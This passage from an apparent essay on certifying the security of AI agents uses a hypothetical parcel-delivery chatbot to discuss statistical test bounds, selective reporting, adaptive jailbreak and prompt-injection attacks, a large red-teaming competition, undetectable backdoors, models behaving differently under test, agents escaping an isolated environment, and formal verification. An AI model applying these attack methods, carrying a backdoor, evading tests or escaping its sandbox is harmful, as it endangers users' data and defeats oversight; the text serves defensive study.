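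A strong prior belief that a system is reliable can lead to high confidence after a passed test, but the test then contributes little to that confidence. In one example, an observer who sees 1,000 hours without a failure concludes that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours, but had already put that chance at 46% before the test. A developer's good record doesn't justify much confidence either. If its last ten products all met the target and nothing else is known, the next one has an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it, assuming the products are similar.

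Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing systems that don't need such high reliability from complex software. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. For Parcel Helper, the equivalent is to rely on the lookup tool's permissions instead of the model.

Littlewood and Strigini noted in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible, so errors in the testing software and the scoring had become relatively more important. They also denied having set a numerical limit for all systems, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect.

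Testers can collect more evidence by measuring near misses. Because a model's replies vary at random, a message that fails once may work on the thousandth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated this chance of success for each test message. They fitted a line relating the ten highest chances to the number of messages tried, then extended it to larger numbers. From 900 messages, they forecast the highest chance among 90,000. For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, 86% of these forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value.

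A certificate could report such a forecast alongside the bound. But in the paper's tests of this kind, about a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. The method also assumes that attackers don't adapt and that later messages come from the same source as the tested ones.

### Selective reporting

Suppose a developer submits an agent with a 0.1% leak rate to 20 laboratories, each with its own 3,000 attacks. The agent has about a 5% chance of passing each test, so the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The developer can then publish a pass without disclosing the failures. Every entry on the certificate would be true, and trusted hardware or a proof would confirm it. But the 5% in the bound is the chance of passing a single test, so it understates the chance of getting at least one pass in 20 attempts.

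A developer can do this without 20 laboratories, by trying several test suites or several definitions of a leak and publishing the most flattering result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. It recommends standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor.

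The most direct remedy is to register every attempt in a transparency log before it starts, as suggested earlier. Each entry should state the number of attacks, the rule for passing and a deadline for the result. A reader who then found one pass and 19 failures would know not to rely on the pass.

Registration also allows a stricter standard. If a developer may make 20 attempts, an agent with a 0.1% leak rate should have at most a 0.25% chance of passing each one, which keeps its chance of passing at least once below 5%. This takes about 6,000 attacks without a leak per attempt, twice as many as before.

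Registering the rule for passing matters as much as registering the attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn that their guarantee must be recalibrated if evaluators choose the steps, the number of tests or the rule after seeing results. Kaur also wants developers to register which failure rates a test can detect.

Developers could still get around registration by testing in private first, or by changing one character of the system prompt so that each submission has a new hash. The log should therefore group attempts by developer and product, and readers should treat a missing result as a failure. Customers would also have to refuse certificates from laboratories that don't register their tests.

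A good scheme should encourage developers to repair an agent and resubmit it. But a patched agent will usually resist the attacks that prompted the patch, so passing the same test suite again is weak evidence that it will resist other attacks. The laboratory should add new attacks to the retest.

### Public tests and secret tests

If a laboratory publishes its suite before the test, anyone can judge the attacks, but the developer can prepare the agent for them. The agent could then pass all 3,000 even if it often leaks on other attacks, and the bound would no longer apply. This can also happen by accident, because developers train models on web text, which may include published tests.

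Secret tests are harder to prepare for, but outsiders can't tell how good the attacks are. Each test also reveals the attacks to whoever runs the agent, unless it takes place in a trusted execution environment (TEE). Even in a TEE, a developer who keeps resubmitting can use the results to tune the agent to the test suite.

Testers can discover faults in a test after publishing its results. BrowseComp measures how well a model finds obscure facts online. Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's scores on it after a better check found more problems that the model had solved in an unintended way. In the multi-agent version, the check flagged 11 problems. Anthropic removed the leaks and reran these problems, and the model still answered eight correctly. The score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. An error that small hardly matters for an average, but scoring one attack wrongly can turn a failed security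 test into a pass.

Models can also behave differently when they detect a test, which makes a clean record weaker evidence about ordinary use.

As one compromise, the laboratory can publish only a hash of the suite before the test and the attacks later. If it publishes the attacks straight after the test, readers can judge them while the certificate is valid, but the laboratory needs a new suite for its next client. If it waits until the certificate expires, it can reuse the suite, but customers have to rely for 180 days on a test whose attacks they can't see. Publishing the attacks may also help criminals, since attacks that failed on Parcel Helper could work on other agents.

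Another option is to draw fresh tests at random. The laboratory publishes a large pool of attacks, and a public lottery picks 3,000 of them after the developer has committed to a system. Outsiders can inspect the pool, and neither the laboratory nor the developer can choose which attacks are drawn. The random draw also satisfies the bound's sampling assumption, although the bound applies only to attacks in the pool. The pool has to be large because a developer could easily prepare an agent for a few hundred attacks.

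A program that generates attacks could replace a fixed pool. VERA builds test cases by combining a type of harm, an attack method and a set of tools, and Feng and colleagues have released 1,600 cases in 124 risk categories. But developers could train on the output of such a program too, which might make their agents better at resisting those kinds of attack without helping against others. For automated tests, random draws still seem the best of these remedies, because readers can judge the source of the attacks for themselves.

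Tests written by skilled people are too expensive to publish after one use, so they may need an independent custodian. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep such collections and control access to them. The public would have to trust the custodian, but less so if a public lottery picked 100 of the 3,000 attacks for publication as soon as the test ended. If outside experts judged all 100 to be serious attacks, the formula from the start of this section would give 95% confidence that no more than 3% of the suite is padding.

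The custodian could also run the suite on a copy of Parcel Helper with a known weakness. Kaur argues that nobody can interpret a pass without knowing how often the same procedure fails flawed systems and how often it fails acceptable ones. If it catches 90% of flawed agents and wrongly fails 10% of acceptable ones, a pass cuts the odds that an agent is flawed by a factor of nine. If it still catches 90% but wrongly fails 85% of acceptable agents, a pass cuts those odds by only a third. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build flawed reference models to make this kind of comparison, but almost none report how often their tests catch these models.

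## Why passing tests does not establish security against attackers

Suppose the laboratory registered its test in advance, outside experts judged the published attacks to be serious, and Parcel Helper resisted all 3,000. This is close to the best possible test result, but the security claim may still be false, because attackers can keep studying the agent until they find a message that works.

### What one leaked address proves

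One leaked address refutes the security claim, but no number of failed attacks can confirm it. Herley (2016) worked out the consequences of this asymmetry in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*.

Despite the paper's title, Herley accepts that some security claims are falsifiable. One successful attack on a system with a given measure disproves the claim that the measure is enough to keep systems secure. But nobody can disprove a claim that something is insecure, or that a measure is necessary. To disprove "all six-letter passwords are insecure", someone would have to produce a six-letter password that no one will ever guess. Herley had used one at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but somebody might still guess it.

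The same applies to certificates. An attacker can disprove the claim that agents that pass a suite are secure by breaking one of them, but nobody can disprove the claim that agents that haven't passed it are insecure, and this second claim helps the issuer sell certificates. Requirements tend to grow because every new attack is a reason to add a test, while no observation shows that an old test is unnecessary. *Uncertainty in Security* (Dekker, 2025) argues from Herley's result that organisations find it easy to add security controls and hard to remove them. A test suite could fill up with obsolete attacks in the same way, which would raise the number on the certificate without making a pass more informative.

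Herley's remedy is to state in advance what evidence would count against a claim. For example, an issuer could claim that certified agents leak fewer addresses per million conversations than similar uncertified agents. Anyone with the figures could then refute the claim if it were false.

A deadline also makes some claims testable. People can check "No address will leak before 13 March 2027" on that date, provided they would notice a leak. But the claim could come true simply because nobody tried to attack the agent. Six months without a leak therefore wouldn't establish the security claim, which is about what attackers can do.

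### Why a better attack-finder doesn't solve the problem

Kang and Kim connect this asymmetry to a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936. In its usual modern form, the theorem is that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Anyone can confirm that a program stops by watching it run until it does, but no finite run can show that a program never stops.

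Leaks have the same logical form. One can show that an agent leaks by giving one input and a number of steps after which the leak has occurred. The claim that an agent never leaks covers all inputs. Logicians call the first kind of claim Σ₁ and the second Π₁, which explains the paper's title.

No leak checker can correctly sort every program into leaky and safe. Any program can be joined to one that is known to leak, so that the leaky program starts only after the first one stops. The joined program leaks if the first program stops, and otherwise never leaks. A perfect checker could therefore be used to determine whether any given program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

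Kang and Kim prove that no automated attack-finder can reliably show that a program is free of leaks, even if it is a model trained on every known attack. Their proof covers any tester that generates attacks by a computable method, tries them and gives up after some number of failures. Any leak such a tester reports is real, because it has found an attack that works, but it will miss the leaks in infinitely many programs.

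Suppose the tester were wrong about only a finite number of programs. Someone could list those programs in a table and correct the verdict on each. The tester and the table together would then be a perfect leak checker, which can't exist, so the tester must be wrong about infinitely many programs. The proof doesn't depend on how the tester chooses its attacks, so better training doesn't change this result.

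The theorem establishes that there are infinitely many such programs, but not how common they are among those that companies deploy. Kang and Kim accept that a better attack-finder will succeed against more of the leaky programs within the same budget. The theorem rules out a tester that is always right, but not one that is usually right about real agents.

### A finite but enormous number of prompts

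The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to a language model with a fixed context. Such a model reads a limited number of tokens and therefore has a finite number of possible inputs, which a laboratory could in principle test in full. If the laboratory also covered every random choice the model can make, the complete results would prove the security claim.

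In practice, the number is far too large. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 possibilities for each position in a prompt. The number of prompts with exactly 1,000 tokens is therefore

> 100,000^1,000 = (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5,000

A laboratory that tried a trillion prompts a second for a trillion years would get through about 3 × 10^31 of them.

Kang and Kim raise this objection themselves. They concede that a computer with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, and that checking every state it can reach would be a proof. They reply that nobody can perform such a check on a real machine, so the number of states is effectively infinite for the defender. That is correct, but it means that the obstacle for real systems is the number of inputs rather than undecidability. People can sometimes overcome that obstacle with an argument that covers many inputs at once.

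An agent can pass a huge random test and still be easy to attack because the number of possible prompts is so large. Suppose that only one 1,000-token prompt in 10^100 extracts an address. A random test would almost certainly not find such a prompt, and the statistical bound on the leak rate would be correct. But 10^4,900 prompts would still work, and an attacker needs only one and doesn't look for it at random.

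### Proving that a particular system is secure

Undecidability rules out a single method that works for all programs. It doesn't stop anyone from proving that a particular program is secure, just as mathematicians can prove individual theorems although no method decides all of them.

Kang and Kim write that such a proof usually relies on an invariant, a property that is true at the start, remains true after every step, and rules out the forbidden event. A possible invariant for Parcel Helper is that the model has never been given another customer's address. This is true at the start of a conversation if the training data and system prompt contain no customer records. It remains true if the lookup tool returns only the logged-in customer's orders and nothing else brings in customer data. While it is true, the model can reveal another customer's address only by guessing.

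This argument covers all 10^5,000 prompts, and people can check it without understanding the model. But it depends on a correct and complete description of the agent, and it works only because the forbidden event is easy to define. No similar argument exists for "the agent never gives harmful advice", because nobody can say exactly which sentences are harmful.

### Flaws that nobody thought to test for

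A test of a barrier covers only the routes the testers know about. OpenAI's isolated environment failed in July 2026 because of a route its testers didn't know about. According to Kang and Kim, the agents got out through the service that supplied software packages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Sometimes testers miss a flaw because nobody has defined it as a failure. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, gives the example of Markup, an image tool that Google introduced with Android 9 in 2018. In 2023, researchers found that when a user cropped a picture, the tool marked the unwanted part as cropped but left it in the file. Markup would have passed a test that checked only the visible picture, yet someone who shared a cropped photograph of a credit card might have revealed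 the whole card.

Böhme concludes that a good benchmark result is not enough reason to treat a security method as generally or permanently effective. He recommends repeatedly looking for an attack that gets past the method, then repairing both the system and the method. After a leak from Parcel Helper, the laboratory should therefore add the message that caused it to the test suite and find out why the suite contained nothing like it.

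### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection to measure what happens when attackers adapt. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had tested with fixed collections of old attacks or automated methods not designed for the defence.

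An adaptive attack is one that someone designs or adjusts in response to the particular defence. Nasr and colleagues used a loop in which the attacker proposes some messages, scores how close each comes to success, keeps the best and uses them to write the next batch. They ran the loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to the text should help. The researchers found these unreliable for language models.
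- In reinforcement learning, one language model writes the attacks and is retrained on its own successes.
- The search method works like breeding. A language model makes variations on the most successful attacks so far.
- More than 500 people attacked the defences in an online competition.

For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
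| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 96% |
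| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Evaded in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Attacks succeeded far more often once the attackers adapted. Against MetaSecAlign, 2% of a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded, compared with 96% after the attackers adapted. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the success rate of fixed attacks was as low as 1%. A laboratory that used the fixed set could have certified any of these three defences.

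Human attackers broke every scenario in a selected group, while the automated search method broke 69% of them. The comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of several hundred people broke it. But real attackers also work in large numbers, and a company suffers if any of them succeeds.

Some details of the experiments limit how far the results apply to a product like Parcel Helper. When the researchers attacked the filters, they let the attacker see the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. A member of the public typing into a chat window sees neither. The researchers also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the table can't be used to rank them. They gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A success rate of 96%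 means that in 96% of cases the attacker eventually found something that worked, possibly after a great many attempts.

### 1.8 million attacks on 22 models

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper from the security firm Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, reports on a public competition in March and April 2025 in which nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 leading models. Each of the 44 scenarios gave the agent simulated tools and a rule to follow, such as not revealing another patient's medical records. The attackers competed for $171,800 in prizes and saw the result of each attempt immediately, so they could adjust the next one. An AI system judged each attempt first, and human experts could review disputed verdicts.

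The competitors made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Although this success rate was low, they broke every model repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour. A certificate that reported only the success rate would give a very different impression of the same agents from one that reported that every model was broken.

The route of the attack mattered a great deal. The paper counts success rates by session, which may include several attempts:

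| Forbidden behaviour | Attacks typed into the chat | Attacks hidden in material the agent reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revealing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |

If Parcel Helper followed the same pattern, attackers would succeed nearly four times as often by hiding instructions in delivery notes as by typing them to the agent.

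The organisers then collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attempt, the attacks produced between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure was close to 100% for most models. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the figures overstate how well a new attack would do. But they show that an attacker can prepare an attack on one company's model and use it against another's. Attacks that had worked on the most resistant models were especially likely to work on others, so they would be useful in a test suite.

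In the competition, larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Those models are now old, and the 2026 results given earlier for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 suggest some progress, but they are not directly comparable with the competition results because the attacks were different.

### Defences that make attacks more expensive

A defence that determined attackers can break may still be worth having. Suppose a company blocks any account after 20 suspicious messages, each of which is an independent attack with a 10% chance of success. An attacker then has an 88% chance of succeeding before the block. If a defence cuts the chance per attack to 0.1%, the attacker's overall chance falls to 2%.

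Some automated methods need far more than 20 attempts. GCG, a well-known gradient method, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to produce a single string of 20 tokens. A company would surely notice an account that sent that many messages.

Nasr and colleagues report a few results suggesting that some defences make attacks harder. PIGuard was harder to get past than the other filters. MELON stopped about a quarter of attacks when the attacker didn't know how it worked, but only 5% when the attacker did. The researchers say that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, but they found that combining several didn't solve the problem. Prompt-based defences seem to have achieved little, because the same kinds of attack worked with and without them.

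However, the effort needed to find an attack protects a system only if every attacker has to make that effort. An attacker can develop an attack on a different model, where nobody will block their account, and then succeed against Parcel Helper on the first attempt. Once someone publishes a working attack, everyone else can use it without developing their own. A certificate that describes a system as hard to attack should therefore also state whether the testers tried attacks that had worked on other models.

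### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest supplier can give a model a backdoor that no test can find in a realistic amount of time. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by making tiny changes, such as altering the last digits of the amount. It could sell this as a service to people with bad credit.

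Their first method works for any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and uses digital signatures like the one on the specimen certificate. The supplier adds a small check to an ordinary model. The check treats some minor details of each input as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the supplier wants. Otherwise, it behaves normally. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing some of the supplier's doctored inputs doesn't help outsiders make new ones.

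This result applies to black-box testers, who can only send inputs and look at the outputs. A tester who could read the model's weights might notice the signature check. The result assumes only that nobody can forge digital signatures. An issuer can hardly reject that assumption, because the certificate's own signature depends on the same kind of assumption.

The second kind of result, called white-box, holds even if the tester has the complete model and the training data, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved it only for two simple kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, and the other is a neural network with a single hidden layer. Both begin with a large set of random numbers. The dishonest supplier trains the model normally but replaces the random numbers with chosen ones that look random. For the first kind of model, detecting the replacement would require solving a problem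 about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer. The result for the second kind depends on a similar assumption, that finding a hidden group in a random network is too hard. Neither proof covers the language models that companies use today.

Suppose a training method always produces a model that small changes to the input can't fool. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in the models it produces, there is a second model in which a small change to any input can alter the answer, and no efficient test can tell the two models apart. An issuer who examines only the finished model therefore can't know which one it is certifying.

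If an agent leaks only in response to validly signed messages, its leak rate under random testing is practically zero. A million clean tests would be an accurate result, but the holder of the key could still make the agent leak every time. The specimen's security claim, which concerns members of the public, might also be true as long as the supplier kept the key to itself. A certificate should therefore state whether its threat model includes the supplier of the model.

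### Removing a backdoor without finding it

One response is to check how the supplier trained the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out that proofs of correct training, like those described earlier, would stop their white-box attack only if they also covered the random numbers used in training. The customer could supply those numbers, or several parties could generate them together. This is practical if the supplier only provides computing power, but much harder if the supplier also decides how to design and train the model.

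The customer can also alter the finished model to try to break the backdoor. More training may not help, because the researchers show how to build signature backdoors that survive it. Adding random noise to each input can work, but only if the customer knows how large the supplier's secret changes are. A supplier who knows about the noise can design the backdoor to withstand it.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to remove some backdoors without detecting them. You ask the suspicious model random questions whose answers can be combined into the answer you want, so you never have to ask it your actual question.

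The simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n. To find 30 + 12 modulo 100, a user picks a random number, say 57, and has the program compute 30 + 57, which is 87, and 12 − 57, which is 55 modulo 100. The program then adds 87 and 55 to get 42. If someone had planted a wrong answer to 30 + 12, this procedure would almost never request that sum. If the program is also wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random, all three answers will still be right at least 55% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result therefore makes an error very unlikely.

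Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend this to machine learning, but only where the correct answers nearly follow certain mathematical rules, such as a linear formula, a polynomial or a small decision tree. They call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models. The approach seems hard to apply to Parcel Helper, because nobody knows how to combine the answers to random messages into the right reply to a customer.

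### A certificate that describes the attackers

Even if tests can't establish the security claim, an issuer can still report how hard people tried to refute it. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Pavlovic's *Towards a Science of Trust* (2015) similarly describes a system that has passed every test as "simply not proved insecure". The value of a failure to break the system depends on who tried. The specimen gives the number of attacks but doesn't describe the attackers, so a reader can't tell whether they were experts or a program that sent out old messages.

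A more useful certificate for Parcel Helper might read as follows:

> Between 1 and 14 September 2026, six testers spent a total of 240 hours trying to make this system disclose another customer's address. Each had at least three years' experience of attacking AI agents. They could type into the chat window and write text in delivery notes. They had read the system prompt and the code of the filters, and they adapted their attacks to the agent's replies. They also used an automated search that made 200,000 attempts, and tried 500 attacks that had worked on other agents. Any tester who obtained an address would have received $10,000, but none of them obtained one. In a copy of the system with a planted weakness, the same team obtained an address after nine hours. These results do not cover a dishonest supplier of the model, attackers with other kinds of access, or methods unknown on 14 September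 2026.

Everything here is a test claim, and each part gives readers a detail they would otherwise have to guess. The testers' knowledge matters because MELON held up better against attackers who didn't know its design. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell human testers about every defence in the system. The prize gives the testers a reason to keep trying, and the planted weakness shows that they could find something.

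Trusted hardware or a proof could confirm the 200,000 automated attempts, but the public would have to take the laboratory's word for the hours, the experience and the prize. The laboratory could make false claims riskier by recording every conversation, putting a hash of the records in a transparency log, and publishing the records when the certificate expires.

Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, already rates some safes this way, by how long they resist skilled attackers with specified tools. A TL-30 rating means the attackers failed to get in within 30 minutes of working time. A safe with this rating may still be possible to open, so buyers can combine it with an alarm that brings a guard within 20 minutes.

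The comparison with safes is useful but imperfect, because every burglar has to spend those 30 minutes, whereas a single successful message can work against every copy of an agent. After 240 hours without a leak, someone who knew nothing else about the agent should, by Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, give another 240 hours of the same effort about an even chance of success. The test therefore doesn't prove that the next attacker will need at least 240 hours.

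Given the results above, many agents will fail such a test. Instead of refusing a certificate, the issuer could report how much effort the first success took, for example, "The testers first obtained an address after 31 hours and 4,200 attempts." Customers could compare these figures between products and decide whether an address is worth that much effort to a thief. Developers would then have a reason to make attacks harder, rather than to look for weaker testers as they would under a pass or fail result.

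The figure would also go out of date. Pavlovic and Seidel (2025), in *Security Science (SecSci)*, write that all security claims have a lifetime, because each one refers to a particular system and a particular model of the attacker, and both may later need revision. If a new AI system can do in an hour what took six experts two weeks, the certificate will still be accurate, but 240 hours of human effort will no longer be a good measure of the effort an attacker needs.

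## Certificates based on proof instead of tests

A test certificate covers only the attacks the testers tried, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated class, including inputs nobody has thought of. The proof also stays valid as attackers improve. Engineers have proved important properties of operating systems and compilers, and researchers are now applying similar methods to AI agents. Most of these newer proofs are about the software around a language model, because nobody can yet prove much about a large model itself.

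### How a proof covers every input

The invariant suggested earlier for Parcel Helper, that the model never receives another customer's address, depends on the lookup tool. Suppose the tool works like this:

> Start with an empty list. Add each order in the database whose customer number equals that of the logged-in customer. Then return the list.

The company wants to prove that the list never contains anyone else's order. This is true at the start, because the list is empty. Each step either leaves the list unchanged or adds one of the customer's own orders, so no step can make the claim false. The claim is therefore still true at the end, however many orders the database holds. To prove this, the company examines one general step instead of running the tool on every possible database.

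Proofs about real programs are too long to check by eye, so people write them in a formal language and use a program called a proof checker to confirm that each step follows from fixed rules. Finding a proof may take years, but checking it is usually far quicker.

In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University used this difference to protect computers from untrusted programs. In their method, proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program attaches a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety policy, for example by reading only permitted parts of memory. The recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. The recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier, because an altered program either fails the check or still obeys the policy.

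A machine-checked proof is publicly verifiable in the strict sense if the developer publishes the code, the proof and the specification (a formal statement of what the code must do). Anyone can then run the checker. Readers still have to trust the checker, decide whether the specification expresses what they care about, and confirm that the published code is the code in use. Böhme stresses that such a proof applies to a model of the software and holds only if its assumptions do.

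### What attackers found in verified software

A microkernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what every other program can access. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the developers of seL4, a microkernel with about 10,000 lines of code, wrote some 480,000 lines of proof for it. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years. The proof took another 11, and developing better tools took nine more.

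The seL4 team proved that the kernel's code does what its specification requires. This rules out several common flaws, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its reserved memory. The team also proved that the kernel enforces its access controls and can stop separate partitions from influencing each other. A further proof showed that the machine code matches the source code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

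About four years after the seL4 team proved that information can't leak between partitions, the Spectre attack broke that guarantee. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. An attacker can sometimes work out a secret from the small differences this makes in running time. The proof was correct, but its specification didn't cover timing. Böhme concludes that seL4 would also need a proof that its running time doesn't depend on secrets, and that such a proof would have to account for many kinds of processor optimisation.

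CompCert is a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine code. Its developer, Xavier Leroy, proved that the machine code behaves as the source code requires. In 2011, researchers reported 325 bugs that they had found by testing C compilers with randomly generated programs. Those in CompCert were in its front end, which the proof didn't cover, and in its model of the processor. The researchers tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no errors in its middle stages, though they had found such errors in every other compiler. CompCert's developers have since repaired and verified the front end.

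HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, tested verified software against professional attackers. At the start, the attackers took over a small quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer. Engineers then rewrote much of the software and proved, among other things, that the quadcopter would ignore any message without valid credentials. The attackers had six weeks and all the source code, but couldn't break in.

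In the next, harder trial, the engineers put the critical software in one seL4 partition and ordinary, unverified camera software in another, and gave the attackers full control of the camera partition. During a flight, the attackers destroyed the camera application, but they couldn't get out of their partition or affect the flight controls. They also failed against a Boeing helicopter with a similar design.

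The attackers' failure is still only a test result. Fisher and colleagues, some of them from DARPA, state that the programme excluded physical attacks and assumed correct hardware, an assumption that Spectre later undermined. But the second trial suggests how proofs could help with AI. The engineers verified a small part of the system and designed it so that untrusted software in the rest could do little harm. A company could treat its language model as untrusted software the same way.

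### Randomised smoothing

Other researchers seek guarantees about the model itself. Suppose Parcel Helper accepts photographs of parcels, and an image classifier sorts them into "damaged" and "undamaged" before the company pays refunds. A fraudster might alter a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to change the classifier's answer from "undamaged" to "damaged". Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that the classifier gives the same answer for every picture within a stated distance of a given one.

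Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave such a guarantee for classifiers of any size. They don't certify the original classifier f but a "smoothed" classifier g, which gives the answer that f gives most often when someone adds random noise to the picture. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. To certify one picture, the algorithm works as follows:

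1. It runs f on 100 noisy copies and takes the most common answer, A, as its guess.
2. It runs f on 100,000 new noisy copies and calculates pA, a lower bound on the probability that f answers A.
3. It sets pB, an upper bound on the probability of any other single answer, to 1 − pA.
4. If pA is above one half, it reports A and a radius R. Otherwise it abstains.

The radius is

> R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

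Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the answer A for every picture less than R away. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding brightness values.

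Suppose σ is 0.5 and pA is 0.99. With two classes, pB is 0.01, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so

> R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) = 1.16

Brightness values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, so a distance of 1.16 spread evenly changes each value by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is three quarters of a step. An attacker can instead concentrate the change, and a distance of 1.0 is enough to change 100 values by 25 steps each, or one value from 0 to 1.

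The guarantee works because a small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. The classifier's answers can therefore change on only a limited share of the copies. In the worst case, the probability of A after a change of size d is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the fraction of a normal distribution below z. In the example, it falls from 99% to 91% at a distance of 0.5, to 63% at 1.0, and to 50% at 1.16, where the guarantee ends.

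The certifier samples the noise itself, from a distribution it knows. This avoids the main problem with testing a sample of attacks, which is that a laboratory can't know how future attackers will choose their messages. The guarantee covers every change within the radius, however an attacker chooses it. With the settings above, each certification has at most a 0.1% chance of reporting a radius that is too large.

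The guarantee reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 gave correct and certified answers for 49% of pictures. The figure was 37% for a radius of 1.0 and 12% for 3.0. The classifier for 3.0 was right about only 44% of pictures even without an attack. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds.

### Whether robustness certificates make a model secure

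Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates of this kind do not yet imply security and may harm it. Their main objection is that a certificate shows how far a picture is from the nearest one with a different answer, but not whether the answer is right. Suppose a fraudster changes a picture of an intact parcel by 3, well beyond the certified radius, and the smoothed classifier answers "damaged" with high confidence. The algorithm would certify that answer too. Even a classifier that ignored its input and answered "damaged" 75% of the time would get a certificate for every picture.

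A second problem is that the certificate may not cover the changes an attacker makes. The radius of 1.16 applies to only one way of measuring distance. By that measure, an attacker who changes every brightness value by a single step moves the picture by 1.52, which is outside the certified region even though nobody would see the difference. Rotating or shifting the picture can also produce a large distance without changing its meaning. The certificates described here don't cover backdoors or stolen models.

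Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use certificates to narrow their search, because a certificate marks out a region where no change to the input can fool the model. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, which conflicts with the aim of public verification. A company could perhaps meet both goals by publishing the proof method and the overall results but withholding the radius for each customer's picture.

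The best reply is that a limited guarantee still rules out some attacks. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but expect people to mistake such guarantees for general protection and neglect other defences. They are probably right about how the guarantees will be marketed, but the mathematics is still useful. The first objection doesn't apply to Cohen and colleagues' figure of 37%, because it counts only pictures that the classifier labels correctly. For those test pictures, no change smaller than 1.0 can produce a wrong answer, apart from a small chance of sampling error. A company can't say the same about a customer's photograph, because it doesn't know the correct label or whether someone has already altered the picture.

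### The scale of neural-network verification

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box. Other methods examine the network's calculations directly, which gives guarantees without sampling error but is much harder for large models.

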